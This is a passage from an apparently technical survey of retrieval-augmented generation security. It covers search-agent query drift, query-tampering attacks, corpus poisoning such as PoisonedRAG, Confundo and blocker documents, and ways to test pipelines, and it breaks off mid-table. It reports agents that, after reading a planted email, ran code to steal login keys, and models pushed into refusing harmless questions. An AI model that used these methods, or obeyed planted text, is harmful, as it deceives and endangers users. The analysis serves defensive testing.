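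As the number of reformulations grew to 50, GenQR's recall fell below that of the original question, while ReformIR's stayed stable. V and colleagues ran this comparison on the 2019 set, which they had also used to tune their settings, so the curves may somewhat overstate performance. They measured only retrieval and did not test whether the better rankings led to better answers.

### Drift over many searches

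An agent that searches ten times has more chances to drift from the original question than one that rewrites the query once. Two 2026 studies describe how agents change their queries in practice, but neither directly measures how often agents drift.

In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.44 million requests made to a research search service between June and December 2025. They grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions, about half of which had more than one query. They then used a language model to classify the step from each query to the next in a sample of the longer sessions. For each type of step, they compared the two queries' embeddings and the documents each query retrieved.

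| Change from one query to the next | Share of steps | Mean cosine similarity of the queries | Mean overlap of their results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower | 22% | 0.78 | 23% |
| Broader | 9% | 0.80 | 23% |
| Another aspect of the topic | 37% | 0.55 | 7% |
| Nearly the same query | 32% | 0.97 | 78% |

Overlap here is the Jaccard index, the number of documents in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of five documents that share two have an overlap of 25%. Queries with a similarity of about 0.8 therefore retrieved mostly different documents.

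In the laptop example, if a rewrite moves the question's embedding from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.90, 0.44), the two versions have a cosine similarity of 0.98. But the passage on repairs now scores 0.90 and the one on returns 0.89, so a search that retrieves only one passage gets the wrong one. The result depends on where the query lies relative to the competing passages, which the similarity between two queries does not measure.

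Low similarity is equally hard to interpret. An agent that has found out which company made a product may next need to search for the company's address. The new query differs a lot from the last one, but the agent is still working on the user's question.

Ning and colleagues also compared the first and last queries of each session. The mean distance, one minus the cosine similarity, was 0.21 for factual questions, 0.22 for instructions and 0.28 for questions that required reasoning. These values might suggest that agents stay close to where they started, but there are three problems with that reading:

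- The logs contain no record of whether the agent answered correctly.
- The service sees only the agent's queries, so the first query in a session may already be a rewrite of the user's question.
- Ning and colleagues used continuity of meaning to decide which queries belonged to the same session, so a large drift could have been counted as the start of a new one.

The logs also suggest how drift might build up. On average, 54% of the new words in a query had appeared in documents returned earlier in the session, rising to 78% for narrower queries. This resembles pseudo-relevance feedback, in which words from one search's results are added to the next query. If the early results are off topic, later queries may drift off topic too. Ning and colleagues caution that the overlap does not prove that the agent took the words from the documents. Agents also seldom broadened their queries, which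 is one way to recover from off-topic results.

Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *A Picture of Agentic Search*, ran the agents themselves, so they knew the user question behind each query. They gave about 205,000 questions from three public collections to three small agents with 3 or 7 billion parameters, and recorded every query and result. The agents tended to alternate between rewriting a query substantially and repeating one they had already tried. They added or removed a few words mainly in the early steps. One 3B agent averaged about one search for every two open-ended research questions, but it searched 186 times on one question.

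A stronger retrieval pipeline with a reranker barely changed these habits, so better search results may not stop an agent from repeating itself. However, the agents were small, and larger models may behave differently.

Pezzuti and colleagues did not collect relevance judgements for the intermediate queries, so they could not tell useful detours from drift. Because the original questions do have relevance judgements, researchers could use the dataset to check at which step, if any, an agent's searches stop finding documents relevant to the original question.

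### Tampering with the query

An attacker who tampers with a query wants the retriever to return a passage of the attacker's choosing. Let q be the question, t the text that the attacker adds and p the chosen passage. With the notation of the top-k rule, the attacker needs

$$\sigma(E(q\oplus t),E(p))>s_k$$

where q ⊕ t is the question with the added text and s_k is the k-th highest score among all the other passages. The chosen passage can be a genuine document that is wrong for this question or one that the attacker has planted. In the laptop example, a rotation of about 10 degrees is enough to put repairs ahead of returns.

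Gradient-guided prompt perturbation (GGPP), a 2024 attack, changes what is retrieved by adding a short string to the query. It uses the embedding model's gradients, which indicate how each change to the string would move the query's embedding, so the attacker needs white-box access to the retriever. Reported success rates were high against the models of the time, even when the prompt told the generator to ignore irrelevant context. The same work produced an effective detector trained on the generator's internal activations, but only a defender who can read those activations can use it, which rules out most pipelines that call a commercial model through an API.

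*DeRAG* (2025) uses differential evolution instead of gradients. This method repeatedly varies and combines candidate strings and keeps those that move the target document up the ranking. With five tokens or fewer, DeRAG matched and sometimes exceeded GGPP's success rates. A detector based on the language model BERT identified the added text only about as well as chance. DeRAG treats the retriever as a black box, but it needs to know how the target document ranks. Many assistants show only their answers, so an attacker might have to develop the string on a copy of the pipeline and hope that it also works on the original.

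*EmoRAG* (2025) uses a much simpler change: a single emoticon in the query made the retriever almost certain to return an unrelated text that contained the same emoticon. The effect was particularly strong when the emoticon came first, and larger models were more vulnerable. The attack works only if the collection contains a matching text, so an attacker would normally have to plant one. A collection of chat messages or customer reviews may already contain such texts, and a user could then trigger the fault by accident.

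These success rates measure different events. DeRAG counts how often the target document reaches a given rank, while EmoRAG reports near-certain retrieval of a matching text. A high rate on either measure does not show that the generator will repeat the passage's claims.

#### How the text reaches someone else's query

*AIP* (2025) alters other people's queries through shared prompt templates, the ready-made instructions that people copy from websites or colleagues and put in front of their questions. Users reuse these templates widely and rarely check them. The attacker publishes a template that reads naturally and works well for most purposes, but its wording steers retrieval on the targeted topic towards the attacker's documents.

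AIP uses a genetic algorithm to search for such a template. It tests candidates on many phrasings of the targeted questions because the attacker cannot know what a user will type. The highest attack success rate reported across experiments was 95%, which assumes that the victim has adopted the template and that the pipeline includes it in the text it embeds.

A planted document might influence an agent's next search as well as its answer, because many of the new words in agents' queries also occur in documents the agents have already retrieved. Ning and colleagues did not test this, but their logs make it plausible.

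#### Defences that act on the query

The simplest protection against a malicious template is to embed only the user's own words for the search and add the template later, for the generator. The template then cannot change what the retriever returns, though it can still affect how the generator uses the passages.

Searching with the original question and checking results against it, as Lin and colleagues and V and colleagues do, protects against drift that starts after the user finishes typing. Neither measure helps if the attacker's text is already in what the system treats as the original question.

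Perçin and colleagues' data suggest that a filter rejecting queries that a language model scores as unnatural would block honest users who type badly and let a fluent template through. GPT-2 Large scored their misspelt questions as less natural than the originals, but scored questions that GPT-4o had padded or made vaguer as more natural.

Spelling correction has similar trade-offs. Perçin and colleagues note that it adds computation and can misjudge specialist vocabulary, such as "agentic", which spellcheckers often flag. It also has less to correct when agents write the queries. Pezzuti and colleagues found spelling errors in about 16% of human-written queries and 5% of agent-written ones. Removing emoticons and unusual symbols would block the simplest form of EmoRAG, but it could damage questions about code or mathematics, where symbols carry meaning.

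### Testing a pipeline for query drift

A test needs questions with known gold passages and several rewordings of each. It can then proceed in five steps:

1. Write or generate rewordings of each kind that users are likely to produce, and have a person remove those that change the correct answer.
2. Run the retriever on the original and the reworded questions and save both top-k lists.
3. Calculate the overlap of the lists and the change in recall@k.
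4. Generate answers and score them in the same way as in the baseline.
5. Repeat the run with the retriever and the generator receiving different versions of the question, to find out which of them causes the loss.

Overlap can be computed without gold passages, but it does not measure whether retrieval got worse. Suppose k is 5. If a rewording replaces three passages but keeps the gold one, the overlap is 2/8, or 25%, and recall has not changed. If it replaces only the gold passage, the overlap is 4/6, or 67%, and the search has failed. Overlap is therefore most useful for choosing which questions to inspect by hand.

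The baseline example had 1,000 questions. The gold passage reached the prompt for 800 of them, and the pipeline answered 730 correctly. Suppose the tester adds typing errors to the questions. The gold passage disappears from 60 prompts and appears in 20 that had lacked it, so 760 prompts contain it. McNemar's test gives (60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a drop this large.

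If accuracy with and without the gold passage stays at 85% and 25%, the number of correct answers should be 760 × 0.85 + 240 × 0.25 = 706. The four runs in the fifth step might then produce these invented results:

| Retriever receives | Generator receives | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 730 |
| Misspelt | Original | 706 |
| Original | Misspelt | 712 |
| Misspelt | Misspelt | 687 |

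The pipeline loses 43 answers in total because of the typos. It loses 24 when only the retriever's input changes, as predicted, and 18 when only the generator's input changes. In this case a better retriever could recover little more than half of the loss. The tester could recover the generator's share only by correcting the question or choosing a generator that handles misspellings better.

With five rewordings per question, average recall can hide inconsistency. Recall might average 0.76 even though the retriever finds the gold passage under all five wordings for only 600 of the 1,000 questions. For the other 400, success depends partly on how the user phrases the question. Reporting both numbers makes this visible. As with repeated runs, the sample size is still 1,000 questions, not 5,000.

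A test of query tampering also needs a harmless control text of about the same length as the malicious one, because padding alone can disturb retrieval. It should use questions that played no part in developing the attack. Suppose a tester develops a malicious template on 500 questions and applies it to 500 others. The attacker's chosen passage reaches the top five for 6 questions with the control text and 190 with the malicious template, and the generator gives the attacker's answer to 120 questions with the malicious template. The retrieval success rate is 38%, and the attack success rate is 24%. The tester should report both rates, the attacker's access to the retriever, and how the template would reach users.

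For an agent, the tester should save the user's exact words and every query with its results, then run a single search with the user's words for comparison. If that search finds the gold passage and none of the agent's queries do, the rewriting has lost it. If no search finds it, the fault may lie in the retriever or the collection. If the agent finds the gold passage but still answers wrongly, the tester should check the final prompt, as in the baseline.

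## Documents planted to be retrieved

An attacker who cannot alter users' questions may still be able to add text to the collection that the pipeline searches. If the laptop shop's assistant indexes a public customer forum, someone could post that customers have 90 days to return a laptop. The attack works only if the retriever selects the post for a question about returns and the generator repeats its claim instead of the handbook's.

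### The retrieval and generation conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, turned these two requirements into conditions that every planted text must meet. The retrieval condition is that the text ranks in the top k for the targeted question. The generation condition is that the generator gives the attacker's answer when it reads the text. With R for the retriever and F for the generator, as in the earlier formulas, the conditions are

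$$x\in R(q,\mathcal{D}\cup\{x\})\qquad\text{and}\qquad F(q,\{x\},P)=y^{*}$$

where x is the planted text, y* is the answer the attacker wants and P is the prompt's instructions.

The two conditions, being retrieved and convincing the generator, can conflict. A text that only repeated the question would rank very high but contain no answer for the generator to use, while a detailed false account of the returns policy might convince the generator but rank below the genuine passages. Zou and colleagues therefore split a planted text into two parts, one for each condition, and require that the part meant for the retriever not weaken the part meant for the generator.

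The attack success rate (ASR) is the product of two rates:

$$\text{ASR}=r_x\,g_x$$

Here r_x is the share of targeted questions for which the planted text reaches the prompt, and g_x is the share of those for which the generator gives the attacker's answer. The formula assumes the tester has left out questions that get this answer even without an attack.

Suppose an attacker targets 200 questions about the shop. The planted text reaches the prompt for 160 of them (80%), and the generator gives the attacker's answer to 96 of those 160 (60%). The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows change one or both rates.

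| Planted text reaches the prompt | Attacker's answer once it is there | ASR | Questions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 48% | 96 |
| 95% | 60% | 57% | 114 |
| 80% | 90% | 72% | 144 |
| 40% | 90% | 36% | 72 |

A high rate on one condition is therefore weak evidence that an attack will succeed. Testers also have to measure g_x in the full prompt, because Zou and colleagues define the generation condition with the planted text as the only passage in the prompt. A text that produces the attacker's answer 90% of the time alone might do so only 60% of the time beside genuine passages. If it is retrieved 80% of the time, multiplying 80% by 90% would predict an ASR of 72%, when the real one is 48%.

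### From retrieval to answers

Early work on dense retrievers measured only the first rate. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) used white-box access to the retriever to write passages meant to rank high for many questions. They then tested the passages on questions they had not used to write them. They counted an attack as successful if at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20.

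The table gives the success rates, in per cent, on Natural Questions, where the collection holds about 2.6 million passages.

| Retriever | 1 planted passage | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on search data | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0 | 10.6 | 28.3 |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 |

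With 500 planted passages, the rate reached at least 50% on all five. Passages written using Natural Questions also worked in other collections when the retriever was Contriever. With 50 of them planted, at least one reached the top 20 results for 94.1% of questions about finance.

The scoring rule may partly explain how one passage can be a near neighbour of most questions. Zhong and colleagues ranked passages by dot product, which depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions, so a passage with a very long vector can outscore the genuine passages for many questions. The passage on repairs did this in the shop example when its embedding became (2, 0).

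In these attacks, passages written for one retriever succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on a similar one and never on a different family of models. None reached the top 20 with BM25. The passages also read unnaturally and are unlikely to make a generator give a particular false answer.

PoisonedRAG, first posted in February 2024, added the second condition. In its best-known result, on Natural Questions, the attackers planted five texts for each targeted question among 2,681,468 clean ones and achieved an attack success rate (ASR) of 97%, while five earlier methods all stayed below 70%. The attack was black-box in a strict sense, since the attacker could not read the collection or query the retriever or the generator, though the attacker did know the question.

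The pipeline retrieved only five passages per question, so five planted texts among 2.7 million could fill the whole prompt and leave no room for the gold passage. An attacker who can plant only one text has a harder job. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG's method with one document per question and Llama 2 7B as the generator, and the attack's ASR on Natural Questions was 58%. Part of the difference from 97% may come from the generator.

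*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack designed to plant only one text per question. Both of its variants outperformed earlier attacks in the paper's own experiments.

### One question, a topic or a trigger

PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG target questions the attacker knows in advance. Other attacks target a whole topic, or any question that contains a chosen word.

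| Target | What the attacker has to predict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A known question | Its wording, or something close to it | PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG |
| A topic | The kinds of question people ask about it | The passages by Zhong and colleagues, each written for a group of similar questions |
| A trigger | A word or phrase that will occur in the question | Phantom, BadRAG, AgentPoison |

An attacker who knows the question needs a text whose embedding is close to the question's. Questions on one topic form a cluster in the embedding space, so a text near its centre can rank high for many of them, but it has to outrank different genuine passages each time. A trigger word is harder to exploit because questions that share a word can have different embeddings and different correct passages, as "Who founded OpenAI?" and "Is OpenAI profitable?" do. The planted text has to score high because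 of the shared word, whatever the rest of the question is about. It should also stay out of the results when the word is absent, or the system's owner will soon notice it.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Phantom, BadRAG and AgentPoison could make the system refuse every question that contained the trigger. On Natural Questions, AgentPoison succeeded 99% of the time, BadRAG 35% and Phantom never.

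BadRAG and Phantom failed at the retrieval stage. Zhang and colleagues report an F1 score for retrieval, which is 1 for perfect retrieval of the planted texts and 0 for none. AgentPoison scored 1.00, BadRAG 0.37 and Phantom 0.00. Phantom's original design assumes white-box access to the generator as well, which the benchmark does not grant, but that cannot explain its failure here because its planted texts never reached the generator. Zhang and colleagues say they reproduced BadRAG and Phantom faithfully but still fell short of the published results.

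They attribute AgentPoison's success to the design of its trigger. Their version of the attack also assumes that the attacker knows the collection's contents and the retriever's parameters. Ordinary users may never type a trigger optimised for the retriever. Chang and colleagues criticise tests that require such triggers in the user's question, because these tests do not show whether the planted text would be retrieved for a natural question. A company's name is a more realistic trigger.

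### Documents that make the system refuse

An attacker may want the assistant to give no answer rather than a false one. For example, a restaurant owner with bad reviews gains if an assistant replies that it lacks the information to summarise them. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, call a text planted for this purpose a blocker document. It makes the generator reply that the context is insufficient, that answering would be unsafe, or that it cannot provide misleading information.

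Shafran and colleagues argue that refusals are harder to detect than false answers. A customer who is falsely told that laptops can be returned within 90 days can check the shop's handbook, but "I don't know" contains no claim to check, and language models often say it for legitimate reasons.

The attacker in this study can add one document, edit it repeatedly, query the system and read its answers, but does not know the embedding model, the generator or k. PoisonedRAG's black-box attacker has less access because it never queries the system. Both attackers know the exact question they are targeting. Shafran and colleagues defend this assumption by citing standard questionnaires, which staff put to an assistant in the same words every time.

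The blocker documents met the retrieval condition in over 97% of cases and never appeared for unrelated questions. Influencing the generated answer is harder than getting a blocker retrieved, because the genuine passages stay in the prompt and outnumber the single blocker. Some blockers contain an instruction to ignore the other passages. The paper's new method needs no instruction, so a filter that detects commands may miss the blockers it produces.

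Models with higher scores on existing safety tests tended to be more vulnerable to blocking, so a good safety score is no evidence of protection against this attack. This may be because a model that readily declines doubtful requests is easier to push into declining a harmless one.

A test of blocker documents needs to measure the refusal rate without the attack too. Suppose a system refuses 12 of 100 answerable questions before the tester plants the blockers and 60 after. If it still refuses the original 12, the attack has blocked 48 of the 88 questions the system answered before, or 55%.

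### Why the early figures may overstate the threat

Zhang and colleagues compared 13 attacks under the same conditions in a benchmark called RAG Security Bench. They used 100 targeted questions for each type of attack, with Contriever as the retriever, GPT-4o-mini as the generator and k = 5. They also built two larger versions of each of five collections by adding more passages that contain the correct answers.

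The table gives the ASR in per cent for 11 of the attacks on Natural Questions.

| Attack | Aim | Original collection | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | False answer | 62 | 11 | 3 |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | False answer | 64 | 15 | 5 |
| Planted instruction, white-box | False answer | 97 | 14 | 10 |
| CorruptRAG-AS | False answer | 89 | 14 | 0 |
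| CorruptRAG-AK | False answer | 88 | 50 | 20 |
| Blocker with an instruction | Refusal | 85 | 3 | 2 |
| Blocker written by a language model | Refusal | 87 | 5 | 4 |
| Blocker optimised on the system's answers | Refusal | 59 | 1 | 1 |
| AgentPoison | Refusal on a trigger | 99 | 5 | 3 |
| BadRAG | Refusal on a trigger | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Phantom | Refusal on a trigger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PoisonedRAG's black-box attack had a 62% success rate on the original collection, compared with the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported. Zhang and colleagues think the generator explains the gap, since the first study used PaLM 2, which Google no longer offers. Scoring could also contribute. Earlier attack papers, including PoisonedRAG, count an attack as successful when the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the output, whereas the benchmark uses GPT-4o-mini to judge each answer. If the attacker's answer were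 "90", the first rule would count "You have 30 days, not 90" as a success, even though the output rejects that answer.

The fall from 62% to 11% and then 3% has a different cause. The expanded collections contain more passages with the correct answer, whereas without an attack most questions retrieve only one such passage from the original collection. The added passages score high, so fewer planted texts reach the top five, and those that do are contradicted by more of the other retrieved passages. PoisonedRAG's retrieval F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.48 and then 0.19.

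In the shop example, extra genuine passages can make it harder for a planted text to be retrieved. With k = 2, the two best genuine passages score 0.96 and 0.80, so a planted text has to score more than 0.80, which means its embedding must lie within about 37 degrees of the question's. If the shop adds a second passage that states the 30-day rule and scores 0.95, the planted text's embedding must lie within about 18 degrees.

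Many real collections lack this protection. A company handbook may state a rule only once, as the original collections mostly do with their facts, whereas a news archive may report the same fact fifty times. The expansions show how much this redundancy helps, so a tester needs to find out whether the pipeline's own collection has it.

#### Split texts and unexpected wording

Splitting documents into passages can also weaken an attack. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confundo* that many earlier tests used very short documents, which the pipeline indexes whole. With longer documents, the attacker does not know where the pipeline will split the text. If a split separates the words that match the question from the false claim, the pipeline may retrieve only the passage with the matching words, which does no harm without the claim.

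Hu and colleagues tested four earlier attacks with passages of 128 tokens and k = 3. With Llama 3 8B as the generator and questions about Harry Potter, the best of them, AuthChain, had an attack success rate (ASR) of only 54%, even when users typed the exact wording the attacker expected. When users phrased the questions differently, the ASR of the earlier attacks fell by a further 40–50%.

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect in conversations. They split each targeted question into several turns and had the system use the whole dialogue to rewrite the last turn before searching. The attacks became less effective, probably because the planted texts no longer matched the query. Rewriting can also lose part of what a user wanted.

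#### Text that never surfaces

Many studies of planted instructions skip retrieval by placing the malicious text directly in the prompt. Chang and colleagues tested whether a retriever would return such text. They planted it in 11 public collections, on subjects from medicine to finance, and ran 100 ordinary questions on each, but it never reached the top five results.

That result applies to a text that contains only a general instruction to the generator. Such a text is unrelated to the question, so a low rank is expected. A false statement about laptop returns would start much closer to a question about laptop returns.

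### How newer attacks regain ground

CorruptRAG-AK keeps much more of its effect than the other attacks when a collection holds many correct passages. Its ASR was between 47% and 66% across the five medium expansions and between 12% and 44% on the large ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the greater influence of each planted text, since CorruptRAG-AK's retrieval scores on the expanded collections are often close to PoisonedRAG's, but more of its retrieved texts change the answer.

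In the attack by Chang and colleagues, the attacker plants one malicious document per question and adds a short fragment to raise its ranking. The attacker can send texts to the pipeline's embedding model through its public interface but has no other access. Fragments of 10 tokens or fewer put the document in the top five results almost every time in seven of the 11 collections. On two harder collections, MS MARCO and ArguAna, fragments of about 15 tokens typically succeeded more than 80% of the time. The attack cost between $0.21 and $0.76 per question with a commercial embedding model.

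The number of documents in a collection made no visible difference. MS MARCO has 8.8 million and another collection, FEVER, has 5.4 million, yet the attack worked almost every time on FEVER. Success depended on the score of the fifth-best genuine document, which a planted text must beat when k = 5. Chang and colleagues call this score the competition level. On MS MARCO, it averaged 0.82 for questions on which the attack failed and 0.75 for those on which it succeeded. A tester can measure it without planting anything, and questions with a low competition level are the ones to examine first.

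Newer embedding models did not stop the attack. On a collection of financial questions, it brought its text into the top five results for at least 90% of questions with all eight models tested, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba. But attackers do better if they know which model the pipeline uses. A fragment made for the smallest Qwen3 model worked on OpenAI's model only 10% of the time. Fragments made for OpenAI's model transferred better, working 74% of the time on average across all eight models.

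#### From the top five to the answer

The attack success rate (ASR) was usually well below 1 even when the planted text was retrieved almost every time. Chang and colleagues planted a text that told the generator to answer "Yes" to every question, and tested it with open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna families. They describe the ASR as often close to 1, but in their detailed results it ranged from 0.1 to 1. Only about a fifth of the combinations of model and collection reached 0.9. Most lay between 0.4 and 0.8, which is still high for a single document.

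The same group also tested agents that search a user's email, using ten questions and the public archive of emails from the energy company Enron. For each question, they planted one malicious email designed to make the system run code that would steal the user's login keys. A single agent based on GPT-4o ran the code in 2–4% of attempts. When several GPT-4o agents divided the work, the rate was 72–80%, depending on the version of the attack.

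Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent that runs code receives only a request from a trusted teammate, never the email behind it. The increase was smaller for GPT-4o-mini, from 22–26% to 36–42%. Both models are now old and the experiment used only ten questions, but it shows that a low rate for one agent does not guarantee a low rate for a system of several agents.

#### Texts that survive processing

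Hu and colleagues' own attack, Confundo, addresses the weaknesses they found in earlier ones. They trained a small language model to write short texts that keep their effect when they are split up and when the question is worded differently. The attacker doesn't need any access to the target system, even to ask it questions. In the test where AuthChain reached 54%, Confundo reached 88% with one planted text per question, and it lost only 7% when users rephrased.

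The results changed little when Hu and colleagues replaced parts of the pipeline. Confundo's training had rewarded similarity to the question under three embedding models and a word-matching score based on BM25. A fourth embedding model, BM25 and a hybrid engine also returned the planted texts almost every time. With other generators, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ASR stayed between 86% and 92%. The passages of Zhong and colleagues had failed completely against BM25, but they had to match large groups of unseen questions. Confundo's training encouraged each text to share words with one known question, which is much easier.

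Confundo can also slant opinions. On controversial questions, it raised the share of answers with a negative tone from 6% to 60% in a system using Qwen3 8B, while two earlier attacks designed for this purpose reached at most 10%. A test that checks only for one false fact would miss this change.

#### Claims spread over several documents

In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) divided a false claim among five documents that each look plausible alone. One document might only emphasise details that make the claim seem likely, while another treats the claim as background. They tested the attack with 100 questions from each of two datasets, in 108 configurations that varied the retriever, the generator, the value of k and the number of collections searched.

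The attack grew stronger as k increased, because more of the five documents could then appear together. Zhang and colleagues had found no such gain for most attacks on their expanded collections, where a larger k also brought in more correct passages. Whether a larger k helps the attacker or the user therefore depends on which documents rank just below the old cut-off. Adding clean collections and using stronger retrievers reduced the attack's influence. Reviewers who inspect documents one at a time would find this attack hard to spot, because none of the five has to look malicious.

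#### Weighing the two cases

Most of the evidence for the newer attacks comes from their designers, who choose the settings and know their own method best. This may leave the older attacks at a disadvantage. Confundo's texts, for instance, are short, which suits the 128-token passages in its main test. It led under settings that Hu and colleagues had tuned for answer accuracy. That was a fair choice, but independent replication would make the size of the lead more credible. CorruptRAG-AK has at least been benchmarked alongside 12 other attacks.

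The early figures are most believable when the question is predictable and its answer appears only once in the collection, as is common with internal assistants. The early figures are a poor guide to open-ended questions about well-covered subjects. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that retrieval alone won't stop a capable attacker, at least in pipelines that rely only on embeddings. They did not test hybrid search or rerankers.

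An average ASR can also be the wrong measure of risk, because an attacker who wants to change one answer, such as the phone number of a bank's fraud department, can succeed even if the method fails on most other questions.

### When the subject of the collection matters

Most of these studies use general document collections. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) compares a technical collection of 67,941 posts from a computer security forum with Wikipedia articles from the FEVER dataset. The attack plants two documents that work together and are meant to be retrieved only for a particular harmful question, such as how to bypass a company's login system.

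Thornton counts an attack as an overall success if both documents reach the top k for the target question and appear for fewer than 30% of harmless questions, a condition he calls stealth. On the security forum, with embeddings alone and k = 5, both documents reached the top k in 19 of 50 attacks (38%), but only 3 (6%) also met the stealth condition. On a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, both documents reached the top k in all 25 attacks, but none met the stealth condition.

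Thornton reports 0% attack success on Wikipedia, even though the planted documents reached the top k every time. The attacks counted as failures because the documents also appeared for nearly all of the harmless questions. A general encyclopedia contains little about login systems, so a planted text on the subject has almost no competition for any question that touches on security. Appearing so often makes the attack conspicuous, but that might not matter to someone who only wants to spread a false claim.

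When search combined embeddings with BM25, none of the 50 attacks on the security forum got both documents into the top five. An attack that targeted both methods got both there in all 25 trials, and 20–44% of the trials succeeded overall. Thornton compares the 20–44% with the original 38% and concludes that hybrid search makes attacks significantly harder. But the 38% does not take stealth into account, and the figure that does is 6%, so the combined attack did better against hybrid search than the simpler one did against embeddings alone. Even so, the two results are not really comparable, because the combined attack was tested on an easier collection, a sample of 2,000 posts.

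Thornton also tried three attacks on 156,777 pages of product documentation from a network security company. Texts written for this collection ranked first or second each time, but texts written for other collections were never retrieved. Those texts had also been written for a different embedding model, so the test cannot separate the effect of the subject from that of the model.

For the generation condition, he placed the documents directly in the prompts of five models, with 15 scenarios each:

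| Generator | Attacks that succeeded, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 |
| Llama 4 | 14 |

The first four are too close to rank. The measure is rough because it matches words and patterns from the planted instructions. A separate model judged that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an unsafe answer in only 1 of 15 scenarios, so some of the nine attacks counted as successful against it may have produced answers that discussed the planted text without endorsing it.

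### Evidence from outside the laboratory

All of these experiments ran on test systems with public data. Chang and colleagues cite EchoLeak as a case outside the laboratory, in which a poisoned email extracted sensitive data without any direct interaction with the user. They call it a real-world incident, but their one-sentence description does not establish that a criminal used it against a victim. When researchers demonstrate a weakness in a commercial product, they provide evidence that the attack can work there, but not of how often attackers try it.

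There is better evidence that attackers could get their text into a common source. Zou and colleagues cite a study that conservatively estimated that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. This estimate covers only access, and whether an edited page changes an assistant's answers depends on both conditions.

An organisation that suspects an attack needs to know when the text in question entered the collection, who supplied it, whether it was in the prompt for the disputed answer, and whether removing it changes the answer. Many systems keep only the question and the answer, not the list of retrieved passages, so investigators cannot tell a planted document from an ordinary error. If an attack blocks an answer, users may not complain.

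### Testing a pipeline with planted documents

A tester should work on a copy of the collection and send the planted documents through the same intake as any other document, so that the pipeline cuts and filters them as usual. The questions should include wordings that the tester did not use when writing the documents. Suppose a test plants one document for each of 100 questions and gives these invented results:

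| How the document enters | Wording of the question | Planted text in the prompt | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly into the index | Expected | 90 | 63 |
| Directly into the index | New | 60 | 39 |
| Through the normal intake | Expected | 70 | 42 |
| Through the normal intake | New | 45 | 27 |

The attack success rate (ASR) falls from 63% under the easiest conditions to 27% under the most realistic ones. Once the planted text is in the prompt, the model gives the attacker's answer in 70% of cases under the easiest conditions and 60% under the most realistic. Of the 36 successes lost per 100 attempts, 31.5 come from the 45 lost retrievals, calculated at the 70% rate, and the other 4.5 come from the drop to 60%. The retrieval stage therefore provides most of this pipeline's protection, and an attacker with a better method for that stage could undo most of it.

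The tester should count correct answers as well as successful attacks. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, PoisonedRAG's black-box attack on the medium expansion of Natural Questions had an attack success rate of 11%, but the system answered only 65% of the questions correctly. The answers to the other 24% were neither correct nor what the attacker wanted, though the system may have failed on some of those questions without an attack.

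A control run with harmless documents of the same length and subject is also useful, because any new passage can push a gold passage out of the top k. If the system loses 5 correct answers in the control run and 40 in the attack, about 35 of those 40 losses come from the content and wording of the planted documents.

A measured success rate of zero still needs a margin of error. If none of 50 planted documents succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6% at the 95% confidence level, by the rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of trials. The result also applies only to the attacks tested. For example, BM25 returned none of the planted passages from 2023 but later returned Confundo's texts almost every time.

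## Retrieved passages that mislead without being planted

A collection can mislead a generator without an attacker's help. Suppose the laptop shop's handbook also says customers may return phones within 14 days. That passage is true and belongs in the collection, but if the retriever selects it for the question about laptops, the generator may answer "14 days".

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give the example of a user who asks when Abraham Lincoln was born. A passage stating that his eldest son, Robert Todd Lincoln, was born on August 1, 1843 is a distractor because it contains the right surname, the right verb and a date, but doesn't answer the question. A random passage about car airbags is also irrelevant, but it contains nothing that could pass for an answer. Retrievers select for similarity to the question, so their mistakes tend to be distractors.

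### Measuring how much one passage distracts

Amiraz and colleagues treat distraction as a matter of degree. They give the generator a question and one irrelevant passage, and instruct it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer. The distracting effect (DE) of passage p for question q is

$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{abstain}\mid q,p)$$

The program reads the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", so the model does not have to write an answer. Before scoring, a separate model removes any passage that states or implies the correct answer.

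One question in the study is when the first airbag was put in a car, and the reference answer is "during the 1970s". One irrelevant passage describes airbag patents from the early 1950s. Another says that in 1987 the Porsche 944 Turbo became the first car with driver and passenger airbags as standard. Llama 3.1 8B abstained with a probability of 0.98 when given the patent passage and 0.66 when given the Porsche passage. Subtracting each probability from 1 gives scores of 0.02 and 0.34. The table gives the scores for all seven models.

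| Model | DE of the patents passage | DE of the Porsche passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
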